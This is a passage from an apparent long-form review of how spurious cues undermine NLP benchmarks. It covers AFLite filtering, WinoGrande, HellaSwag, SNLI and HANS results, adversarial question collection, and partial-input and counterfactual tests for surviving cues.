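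They also built a faster classifier, a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. It uses hand-picked features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training questions. On questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for a baseline that uses the most frequent answers, and it relied almost entirely on that average. Dishwashers, for example, vary little in size, averaging 90 cm with a standard deviation of about 3 cm. A designer who knows this can choose objects that vary more, which may be better than deleting the questions.

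The choice of classifier strongly affects which questions get flagged. The language model selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 questions were in both sets. Random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because the language model's ranking subtracted what it could already answer before training. But even when Brown and colleagues used the same kind of ranking and replaced Qwen2-7B with a Llama model of similar size, only about 60% of the 1,000 highest-scoring questions stayed the same. The average score is therefore better evidence about a test than a single question's score is about that question.

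### Cues that combine the question and the options

An options-only filter cannot detect a cue that depends on the question. Suppose one item asks which tool drives a nail, another asks which tool drives a screw, and both offer "nail gun" and "screwdriver". A model given only the options has no basis for answering the two items differently, so it gets one of them right. A program that picks the option containing "nail" or "screw", whichever word is in the question, gets both right without any information about what the tools do. Training the classifier on the test set doesn't help if its input is still only the options.

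Brown and colleagues' classifier also reads the question, so it could learn this trick. But it never receives the image, and they acknowledge that it misses any cue that depends on it. For instance, some of ExAct's wrong options add an action that never happens in the video, such as tightening a brake lever. A model may be able to reject that option because nobody touches a lever, without judging how well the person repairs the bike. A classifier that doesn't receive the video can't use this cue, so the cue wouldn't lead the filter to flag the question.

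A filter that sees the whole item can find such cues, but like AFLite it may also delete questions that the model understood.

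## What models learn from filtered training data

Builders also use filtering to prepare training data, hoping that a model that sees fewer spurious cues will learn the intended reasoning. The best evidence for this comes from SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues trained separate versions of RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI training examples, on 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random 182,000. They trained each version five times with different random seeds, then tested the models on other inference datasets without further training.

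### Gains on HANS and mixed results elsewhere

The clearest gains were on HANS, where every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. Le Bras and colleagues report results only for the pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow, so a model that answers "entailment" because the words match gets them wrong. In the first of three groups, word overlap, the hypothesis may rearrange the premise's words, as in the example of the actor and the judge. In the subsequence group, it copies an unbroken run of words, such as "the lawyer slept" from "The judge next to the lawyer slept". In the constituent group, the copied words also form a complete grammatical unit, as "the judge slept" does in "If the judge slept, the lawyer left".

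The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy on each group, with the standard deviation across the five runs. Guessing between "entailment" and "not entailment" would score 50%.

| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 21.7 ± 7.1 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |

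RoBERTa scored higher on all three groups when trained on the filtered data than on the full dataset, which has three times as many examples. The subsequence gain of 18 points is large compared with the variation between runs. The constituent gain is less certain because scores varied so much between runs on the filtered data. Even when trained on filtered data, RoBERTa got most of the subsequence and constituent pairs wrong, so it still relied heavily on those two shortcuts.

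Part of the gain could come from a change in the mix of labels. AFLite left many more neutral examples than contradictions in SNLI, and Le Bras and colleagues don't report how many entailments it kept. If it deleted entailments more often than other examples, a model trained on the rest would answer "entailment" less readily. It would then score higher on these pairs without having learned more about grammar. Scores on the other half of HANS, where "entailment" is correct, would show whether this happened, but Le Bras and colleagues don't report them.

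Results on two other collections were mixed. The NLI Diagnostics are hand-written examples sorted by the skill they require. Compared with the full dataset, training on the filtered data raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.9% on world knowledge and by about one point each on logic and word meaning, but lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% on examples that depend on who did what to whom. Training on a random third of the data gave the highest accuracy on world knowledge, 56.4%, so the gain there can't be attributed to the filter. On the NLI stress tests, which include typos and irrelevant additions, accuracy with the filtered and full datasets differed by at most 1.5 points. If RoBERTa had simply stopped answering "entailment", its accuracy would probably have fallen further on the diagnostics, which include entailments. A smaller shift away from that answer could still explain some of the HANS gain.

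The researchers also used Adversarial NLI, for which crowd workers wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool a model. They trained one RoBERTa model on full SNLI and another on filtered SNLI, then trained both further on each round's examples. The model that started from filtered data scored 65.1% on the first round, against 58.5% for the other model, 49.1% against 48.3% on the second, and 52.8% against 50.1% on the third. They ran this comparison only once and did not include a random subset, so the two smaller gains could easily be noise.

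Filtering helped much less with images. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% on it after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept. Filtering with AFLite therefore recovered only 1.9 of the 12.1 points lost when the same share of photographs was deleted at random. A smaller EfficientNet showed the same pattern, scoring 16.5%, 5.9% and 7.2%.

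Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. RoBERTa had already learned a lot about language before it was trained on SNLI, whereas the image classifiers had to learn everything from their training photographs. In both cases, training on AFLite's subset worked better than training on a random one. But it worked better than training on the full dataset only for RoBERTa, which didn't need the deleted examples to learn the basics.

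### Training on WinoGrande's filtered questions

WinoGrande shows that even a pretrained model may need the deleted examples. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa stayed at chance after training on its 9,248 filtered questions. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on about as many questions from the larger training set, so the number of questions does not explain the failure. About three quarters of the larger set consists of questions that AFLite had deleted, and RoBERTa's best score of 79.1% depended on them.

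A critic of filtering can take this as direct evidence that models trained on filtered data do not learn the intended reasoning. If the filtered questions require common sense and 9,248 of them are enough to teach some, RoBERTa should have scored above 50%. The critic can also question the 79.1%. AFLite kept questions with predictability scores just under 0.75, so weaker forms of the deleted patterns may remain in the test. A model would learn those patterns best from the deleted questions, where they are strongest.

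A defender can reply that RoBERTa needs easy examples to learn the task. On this view, its common sense comes from pretraining, and the deleted questions teach it to apply that knowledge to a sentence with a blank. The questions that survived the filter are too hard to teach this by themselves. The defender can add that every test question passed the filter, so matching positive words with positive words, which solves the deleted questions about monkeys and climbers, should help much less on the test.

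The scores fit both accounts. Researchers could test the two accounts by training RoBERTa only on the deleted questions that don't follow the sentiment pattern. If its score on the filtered test hardly changed, the pattern could not explain much of the 79.1%.

The failure to learn from the filtered questions is also close to what AFLite is designed to produce. Le Bras and colleagues describe the goal as a dataset in which learning from one part does not help a classifier predict the rest. This is useful in a test, because nobody can raise a score by learning the dataset's spurious cues. But if a training set had this property perfectly, a classifier could learn nothing from it that would help on the test, including the intended reasoning.

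AFLite removes only examples that simple classifiers can predict from a particular set of embeddings, and it stops before removing all of them. RoBERTa can therefore still learn from filtered SNLI, where Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data less strictly than the test set. For WinoGrande, AFLite produced the test set and the small training set in a single run, so the same setting made the test hard and the training set hard to learn from.

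### Transfer to other tests of common sense

Training on the full WinoGrande training set helps models on other tests. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on it, and the model scored 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas, which it had not trained on. The table compares training on WinoGrande with training on Rahman and Ng's pronoun questions. PDP is a set of 80 pronoun questions used in the 2016 Winograd contest, and KnowRef contains similar problems taken from web text.

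| Test | Trained on Rahman and Ng's questions | Trained on WinoGrande | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 83.1% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| PDP | 86.3% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| KnowRef | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.0% |

The seven-point gain on the Winograd schemas is about 19 questions out of 273, and the gain on PDP is one question. WinoGrande also has more than 20 times as many training questions as Rahman and Ng's set, so the comparison doesn't show that each WinoGrande question is better for training.

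Sakaguchi and colleagues find it more surprising that training on WinoGrande helps RoBERTa on COPA, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a given event and involves no pronouns. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after training on COPA alone and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande first. They see this as a sign that models learn common-sense knowledge from WinoGrande. However, they could not reproduce the higher COPA score others had reported for RoBERTa, so their baseline may have been too low and the gain overstated.

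They add that all these results should be taken "with a grain of salt", because the older tests also contain spurious cues, and a model trained on many similar questions may have become better at using those cues. They leave to future work how much of the improvement comes from cues and how much from better common sense.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the Winograd experiment in *Back to Square One*. They retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 89.7% on the original schemas, nearly the same as before, and 89.5% when they left out the 37 schemas that annotators had marked as associative. The cues that people notice therefore explain almost none of the model's success, but it may use others that people don't notice.

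These transfer results are not evidence that filtering helps, because the training set included the 31,000 questions that filtering had removed. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report how well a model transfers after training on the filtered questions alone.

### Testing models before any training on the task

Elazar and colleagues doubt that any training set can teach general common sense. In one Winograd schema, a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of steel. A WinoGrande training question compares a steel property with a wooden one and asks which was harder. A model might learn from the WinoGrande question that steel is hard and use this to answer the Winograd schema, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. There are far too many such facts for a training set to cover. They think a model should get its common sense elsewhere and learn only the format of the questions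 from the training set.

They therefore tested what language models could do before any training on the task. BERT and its relatives are trained to fill in missing words, so the researchers put each question in that form by replacing the pronoun with the correct answer and hiding the word that differs between the twins. For example, the model chooses between "large" and "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the trophy is too ___." The twin ends with "because the suitcase is too ___." An earlier method had models choose between the two nouns, but "trophy" and "suitcase" may break into different numbers of word pieces. The number of gaps then reveals which noun the model is filling in, so the two probabilities aren't comparable.

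The table shows results for four of the six models tested. The group score counts a pair only if the model gets both twins right, so random guessing gives 25%. The Winograd results exclude the associative items.

| Model | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, group score | Winograd, group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 55.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| RoBERTa, large | 54.9% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
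| ALBERT, smallest version tested | 52.8% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| ALBERT, largest version | 58.7% | 20.8% | 54.8% |

No model reached 25% on WinoGrande. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models all perform at chance level on this test and that the apparent progress on Winograd-style questions came mostly from training on the task.

The scores do not fit random guessing, though. Guessing would get both twins right in 25% of pairs, one right in 50% and neither in 25%. The two percentages for the largest ALBERT imply that it got both right in 20.8% of pairs, one right in 75.7% and neither in 3.5%. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same word for both twins, so ALBERT strongly preferred one word in most pairs, perhaps because that word is more common. When it chose different words, it matched them to the right sentences about six times out of seven. By the same calculation, RoBERTa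 got both right in 12.5% of pairs and neither in 2.8%.

This suggests that the models had some relevant knowledge that was usually too weak to overcome their preference for one word. They were still bad at what the twins are meant to test, since they chose the same word for both. But a group score below 25% does not show that they had learned nothing useful in pretraining.

The much higher scores on the Winograd schemas may also have several explanations. Elazar and colleagues give these scores less weight because they found more spurious cues in the older test. Some of the schemas may also have been in the models' training data, since the researchers found the trophy sentence on websites in a web crawl of the kind used to train RoBERTa. Another explanation they suggest, unrelated to cues, is that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural. "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden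 property" is an odd sentence, and a model trained only on ordinary text may handle it badly regardless of what it has learned about steel.

Changing the question format adds some uncertainty. To check its effect, the researchers trained RoBERTa on both versions of the same questions. It reached a group score of 65.0% in the new format and 55.9% in the old one, so they argue that the new format, if anything, raises the models' scores. However, they compared only trained models, and a format that is easier to learn isn't necessarily easier for a model that hasn't been trained on it.

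### How quickly training helps

Elazar and colleagues then trained the models on increasing numbers of WinoGrande questions. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on single sentences, followed by the group score, averaged over three runs.

| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.5 / 11.7 | 52.8 / 10.2 | 58.2 / 19.9 |
| 2,000 | 51.4 / 22.3 | 49.7 / 16.4 | 62.9 / 53.3 |
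| 8,000 | 48.3 / 29.3 | 50.4 / 39.3 | 67.4 / 55.4 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 / 39.3 | 60.4 / 53.1 | 76.8 / 64.2 |

They describe the improvement as slow and conclude that large training sets do little to improve models' general common sense. They recommend using WinoGrande for testing but not for training.

ALBERT's rapid early gain complicates this conclusion. Its group score rose from 19.9% to 53.3% after training on fewer than 2,000 additional questions, far too few to supply the missing facts about the world. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may already have had the facts and learned from the training how to reason with them. If so, pretraining had provided more common sense than the tests without training suggested.

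The gain is smaller in the single-sentence scores. ALBERT's rose by less than five points over the same range, and BERT's hardly changed between 100 and 16,000 questions, although its group score more than tripled. If both scores come from the same pairs, the share of pairs in which BERT got both sentences wrong rose from about 5% to 30%. So BERT mostly learned to change its answer when the word changed, without learning which answer was right. ALBERT did improve, from 58.2% to 76.8% on single sentences, but more gradually than its group score suggests.

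### Questions written to fool a model

Dataset builders can also pay people to write questions that a model gets wrong, instead of deleting the ones it gets right. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested how useful such questions are as training data. Crowd workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus of $0.15 for every question that a model got wrong, on top of $0.75 for each set of five.

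For the passages on which at least one question fooled BERT, they built three training sets of about 11,300 questions:

- the questions that fooled BERT,
- a random selection of the questions written to fool it, whether or not they had succeeded,
- a random selection of the questions written without a model.

Every set had the same number of questions about each passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer exactly matched the correct one after training on each set. The last column uses Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

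| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written without a model | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Written without a model | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled BERT improved its performance on other such questions but worsened it on ordinary ones. It also raised RoBERTa's score by 6 to 9 points on three earlier adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on 12 other question-answering datasets than models trained on ordinary questions. They conclude that adversarial training data offers no clear benefit when the test questions come from a different source.

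The first two rows are especially relevant to filtering because the same group of workers wrote both sets of questions with the same incentive. The only difference is that the first set excludes the questions BERT got right. This selection added 1.2 points on the adversarial test but lowered scores by 4.6 points on ordinary questions and 9.2 on Natural Questions. So most of the benefit came from how people wrote the questions, while discarding the ones BERT could answer caused most of the harm. AFLite selects more gradually and uses embeddings, so the harm from its filtering may be different.

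Selecting for difficulty also changes what the questions are about. Kaushik and colleagues found that more of the adversarial questions required numerical reasoning. Training on them gives a model more examples of that reasoning and fewer of everything else, which could lower its accuracy on ordinary questions even if the training reduced its reliance on spurious cues.

Adding the adversarial questions to ordinary training data avoids some of the harm. When the researchers combined them with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored 72.6% on that dataset, compared with 73.0% when they added ordinary crowd questions instead. But on the ordinary crowd questions, it scored only 58.3%, compared with 75.0%. More rounds of collection may also help. Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eric Wallace and others in which models did better after training on adversarial data collected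 over many rounds.

### Training on cues and testing without them

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that some spurious cues always survive filtering, and that a filtered training set only makes it harder to see whether a model has learned to ignore them. They propose instead to train a model mostly on examples that can be solved with these cues and test it on examples where the cues give the wrong answer, so that it can pass only by learning something beyond the cues. They suggest this as an additional way to evaluate models, and don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

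One of their methods for sorting the examples uses a trained RoBERTa to divide a dataset into ten clusters of similar examples. If most examples in a cluster are contradictions, for instance, they treat its entailments and neutral examples as counterexamples to whatever pattern the cluster's examples share. They then remove the counterexamples from the training set and keep only counterexamples in the test set.

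On MultiNLI, this left 79% of the training data. Reif and Schwartz trained a larger RoBERTa on the reduced sets from this method and two others. It averaged 88.4% on the ordinary test, compared with 90.4% when trained on the full set. With the clustering method, its accuracy on the counterexamples fell from 71.9% to 50.5%, a drop that the ordinary test would have barely revealed. Deleting the same number of training examples at random had no effect.

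The effect on HANS was even larger. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9% on the pairs where word matching gives the wrong answer and stayed at 99.8% on the pairs where it works, so the model now followed the shortcut almost every time. This supports the idea behind filtering, that the mix of training examples affects whether a model relies on a cue. It also suggests how AFLite may have improved RoBERTa's HANS scores. MultiNLI has few examples that break the word-overlap rule, and deleting predictable examples makes those examples a larger share of the data.

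If counterexamples are what matters, a filter can only help when the dataset contains some. Reif and Schwartz tested this by removing the counterexamples from training sets and then filtering what remained. Using a method from *Dataset Cartography* (2020), they kept the third of the examples for which a model's confidence in the right answer varied most during training. Accuracy on MultiNLI's counterexamples rose only from 50.5% to 51.4%, and on those of QQP, a test of whether two questions are duplicates, from 31.3% to 32.5%. A training method that gives less weight to examples a biased model finds easy did no better than filtering. Models trained on the full sets, which included the counterexamples, scored 71.9% and 73.5%.

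This kind of selection also depends on having enough data. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), a follow-up to *Dataset Cartography*, reports that models trained on small sets of these high-variation examples performed worse.

Returning counterexamples to the training set was more effective. Restoring 20% of them recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Further gains came slowly, and even with 70% restored, the model was still less accurate than one trained on all the data. A builder who knows which shortcut a model uses may therefore gain more from adding a few examples that contradict the shortcut than from deleting many that follow it.

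Reif and Schwartz concede that removing every counterexample they could find is artificial, since most real datasets contain some. They also tested only models trained on the full task, not models that learn from a few examples in a prompt, which they expect to be less sensitive to a dataset's cues.

Larger and newer language models still rely on shortcuts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes large models that tend to prefer option A or to agree with the user, because these habits lowered their error in training. It treats further training on data balanced against the shortcut as the gold standard for removing it. Users often lack the labelled data or model access this requires, so the paper proposes a method that is applied to the finished model and often works nearly as well. Balancing the data requires someone to have noticed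 the shortcut, whereas AFLite's main attraction is that it can remove cues nobody has identified.

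## Testing for surviving cues by withholding part of the question

Partial-input tests can also check a finished benchmark for surviving cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Decide which part of each question to keep.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test questions.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training questions.
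4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test questions.

The tester then compares the result with chance, which is 50% for a test with two options and balanced answers. Luck alone moves a score away from chance by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions and p is the probability of guessing right. With 500 two-option questions, that is about 2.2 percentage points. A score of 53% is therefore weak evidence of a cue, while 60% is strong evidence.

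Testers often prompt an existing language model with the shortened questions instead of training a model on them. This is quicker but can miss patterns that a trained model would learn, as Brown and colleagues found on VSI-Bench.

### Hiding parts of WinoGrande's sentences

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues ran two such tests, which they call controls, on WinoGrande and the original Winograd schemas. One control removes both candidates, so the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both cases, the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

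The researchers tested RoBERTa, trained on full WinoGrande sentences, only on complete pairs, 284 from WinoGrande's development set and 136 from the Winograd schemas. Each table cell gives the accuracy on single sentences, followed by the group score. Random guessing would give 50 / 25.

| Test | Full sentences | Candidates removed | Pronoun clause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 71.49 / 58.45 | 53.07 / 31.05 | 53.11 / 22.34 |
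| Winograd schemas | 89.71 / 79.41 | 60.72 / 40.35 | 64.88 / 33.88 |
| Winograd schemas without associative items | 89.45 / 79.09 | 58.06 / 34.41 | 59.90 / 25.00 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the original schemas contain many spurious cues and that WinoGrande contains far fewer, presumably because of AFLite. But they did not run the controls on the questions AFLite deleted, so the difference could also come from how the crowd workers wrote and checked WinoGrande's questions.

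The group score is also an unreliable measure of cues because it drops whenever a model gives both twins the same answer, as models often did before training on the task. A more informative test compares how often the model gets both twins right with how often it gets both wrong. Without a cue, these outcomes should be about equally common. If s is the accuracy on single sentences and g is the group score from the same pairs, the share of pairs with two wrong answers is 1 − 2s + g.

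On WinoGrande with the candidates removed, this gives 31% of pairs with both right and 25% with both wrong. With only the pronoun clause, the figures are 22% and 16%. Either gap could plausibly be due to chance in fewer than 300 pairs, so the group score of 31.05% with the candidates removed is not firm evidence of a cue. The score of 22.34% with only the pronoun clause also doesn't show that the clause is free of cues.

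The Winograd schemas without the associative items show that the group score can be misleading. RoBERTa clearly learned something about the answers from the pronoun clause alone, even though its group score, the share of pairs with both twins right, was exactly 25%, as expected from guessing. It got both twins wrong in only 5% of pairs.

WinoGrande probably still contains some cues too. Elazar and colleagues repeated the controls after training RoBERTa to choose between the options with its original word-prediction layer instead. The group scores on WinoGrande fell to 17.69% and 14.18%, and the researchers suggest that this version relies less on cues. But its single-sentence scores rose slightly, to 54.87% and 54.43%. These figures imply that with the candidates removed, it got both twins right in 18% of pairs and both wrong in 8%. With the pronoun clause alone, it got both right in 14%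 and both wrong in 5%. Chance would rarely produce gaps that large. The effect is still small, since the same model scored 70.95% on full sentences.

Both controls could underestimate the cues. The researchers trained RoBERTa on full sentences, and it may do badly on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar. WinoGrande's builders had avoided this problem by retraining their models on the words near the blank.

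A model can also do well under these controls for reasons other than a cue. Elazar and colleagues call the shortened sentences nonsensical and expect people to fail on them, but they don't report testing this. Someone who knows that the options are a trophy and a suitcase can probably work out which doesn't fit into the other. RoBERTa got both trophy sentences right under both controls, although Trichelair's annotators had found no association in them. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised this popular example. RoBERTa also solved a schema about a man with broken ankles who walks with crutches, in which "they" will soon be "unnecessary". Their simpler explanation for this is that "unnecessary" suits crutches much better than ankles.

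### HellaSwag without its contexts

HellaSwag does much worse when testers hide the context. In the 2026 revision of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov and colleagues tested ten language models on the 10,042 questions in its public validation set. They did not train the models on the task. For each ending, they computed the average log-probability of its tokens,

L = (1/n) Σ log P(token t | the text before it),

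where n is the number of tokens, and counted the ending with the highest L as the model's answer. With the context removed, L measures only how likely the ending is as a piece of text.

On average, about 68% of the predictions stayed the same without the context. The researchers infer that the context isn't decisive in those cases. This is too strong, because a model can reach the same answer in two ways. The larger of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 84% with the context and 62% without it. If its successes with and without the context were unrelated, its answers would still agree on about 54% of the questions (0.84 × 0.62 + 0.16 × 0.38/3), compared with the 71% observed.

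The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. Without the context, the ten models scored between 32% and 65%, where guessing would score 25%, and all ten chose the right ending on 18% of the questions. If their successes were independent, all ten would have been right on only about 0.04%. Almost any language model can evidently answer some of the questions without the context.

On other questions, a wrong ending looks more likely than the right one until the model reads the context, which is what the adversarial filter was meant to achieve. No model found the right ending without the context on 25% of the questions, whereas ten independent guessers would all miss on only 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% of them.

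Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate every question to find out what reveals the correct answers. It marked 85.1% of the questions as having at least one wrong ending that is implausible in any context. One such ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

That percentage is uncertain. Two people annotated 100 of the questions by the same criterion and agreed on only 40% of them. Gemini's labels matched one annotator's on 79% of the questions and the other's on 47%. One absurd ending also doesn't give away the answer, since three other endings remain.

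Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions and in the right ending for 24.1%. Much of this difference arises because each question has three wrong endings but only one right one. If wrong endings had errors as often as right ones, about 56% of the questions (1 − 0.759³) would have at least one faulty wrong ending.

Length also affects the models' answers. The later words in a longer ending have more text before them and are easier to predict, so L tends to be higher. A small Llama model scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. But the right ending is the longest in only about 23% of the questions, so a preference for long endings changes which questions a model gets right and probably doesn't raise its overall score.

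### HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande compared

Chizhov and colleagues released their checks as BenCheck, a software package that audits multiple-choice benchmarks. They used it to test Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. In one version they deleted the question and kept the options, and in another they replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text.

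| Benchmark | Guessing | Full question | Question deleted | Question replaced with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Without the question, Gemma kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing on both HellaSwag and PIQA. It lost its whole margin on WinoGrande, although that margin was only 9 points to begin with.

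WinoGrande's result is weak evidence that the benchmark is free of cues. Deleting the sentence leaves only two short options, such as "trophy" and "suitcase", and Chizhov and colleagues point out that WinoGrande's one-word answers give a model little to exploit. When both twins of a pair are present, a preference for one option also gets one twin right and the other wrong. Even the questions about the monkey, which AFLite deleted, would pass this test. Controls that hide only part of the sentence are much more informative for WinoGrande.

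The last column shows that the way of hiding the question affects the score. Gemma scored 12 points lower on HellaSwag with filler than with a blank, though filler gives it no more information about the answer. A low score can therefore be a reaction to strange input. Testers who prompt a model should try several ways of hiding the text and treat the highest score as a lower bound on how much the remaining text reveals about the answer.

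BenCheck can also replace the right answer with "none of the above." Among the questions Gemma had originally answered correctly, it chose the replacement only 6% of the time on HellaSwag and 5% on WinoGrande. It may have been picking the best available option, whether or not that option was right. But a model may also avoid "none of the above" because the phrase is an unlikely way to continue a sentence.

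Chizhov and colleagues recommend BenCheck for initial screening but warn against relying on it to select individual questions. Removing every HellaSwag question it flags would eliminate most of the questions based on video captions and leave mainly fragments of how-to articles.

### Cues spread across two parts

A score at chance doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of spurious cues, because some cues, such as the matching words in the nail gun and screwdriver questions, depend on two parts of the question at once. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial inference dataset. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label.

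| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

In the simplest version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. Each code word occurs once with each label, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't do better than 33%. A model given both can score 100% by memorising the table, without understanding any language.

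They found a milder case in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. The extra word let it correctly answer about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. For example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the noun was "camera". In SNLI's training data, premises that end in "camera" often describe children smiling at one, but that association doesn't establish whether this particular boy is crying.

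Keeping a different or larger part of the question doesn't rule out surviving cues. Each partial-input test checks one guess about where a cue might be, and, as Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance.

### Whether a model uses the cue

A high score on part of the question shows that a cue is available, but a model given the whole question may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. One hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. Moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the label from contradiction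 to entailment.

A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of these examples wrong. An ordinary RoBERTa, trained on full SNLI examples, got about 73% of the 300 edited examples right. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but 42% on changes from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa does use the premise, despite the cues in its training data, but they acknowledge that strong cues still override the premise in some cases. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test. Cues may account for some of the 18-point difference, but the edited examples may also be harder for other reasons.

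Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates it by replacing each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right label becomes "neutral". A model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" before the swap and gives the same answer afterward is probably ignoring the premise. Deleting the premise would be simpler, but the model might then change its answer only because the input looks strange, whereas an input with a swapped premise looks normal.

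The researchers ran this test on ten datasets and found that models' reliance on cues depended mainly on the dataset. When they gave GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt, it became more accurate, but its answers depended less on the swapped part. So a model can become more accurate while relying more on cues. The test requires a default answer such as "neutral", so it doesn't transfer directly to HellaSwag, where a model must always choose one of four endings.

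*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a more targeted edit to study AI judges that try to locate the error in an AI agent's failed attempt at a task. The researchers move one suspected cue within the record of the attempt and leave the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible. They also report gains and losses separately, because a judge's overall advantage over a predictor that uses only cues can hide losses. In the HellaSwag audit, which allows the same comparison, adding the context changed the larger Qwen model's answer from wrong to right on 24% of the questions and from right to wrong on 2%.

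### Working out the hidden question

A model can sometimes answer from the options alone by reasoning, in which case there may be no spurious cue. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from HellaSwag and two tests of knowledge, ARC and MMLU. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer position. The largest LLaMA-2 model had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. The researchers suggest that HellaSwag's mix of human and machine text may be the reason.

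The researchers tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorised answers, they showed them the question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with blank options, and asked for the correct letter. The models almost never did better than always choosing the most common letter would have, so they had probably not memorised the letters. The researchers then showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models were less accurate this way than when they saw all the options together, so they had probably been comparing the options.

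Finally, Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing directly from the options, and on HellaSwag it was more accurate for three of the four models. They examined 50 ARC questions that LLaMA-2 got right this way. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had written, and about 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. They conclude that the ability to infer the question is impressive but doesn't explain all of the models' accuracy.

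Inferring the missing context from the four endings also can't explain the main audit results for HellaSwag, because Chizhov and colleagues scored each ending separately, without showing the models all four together.

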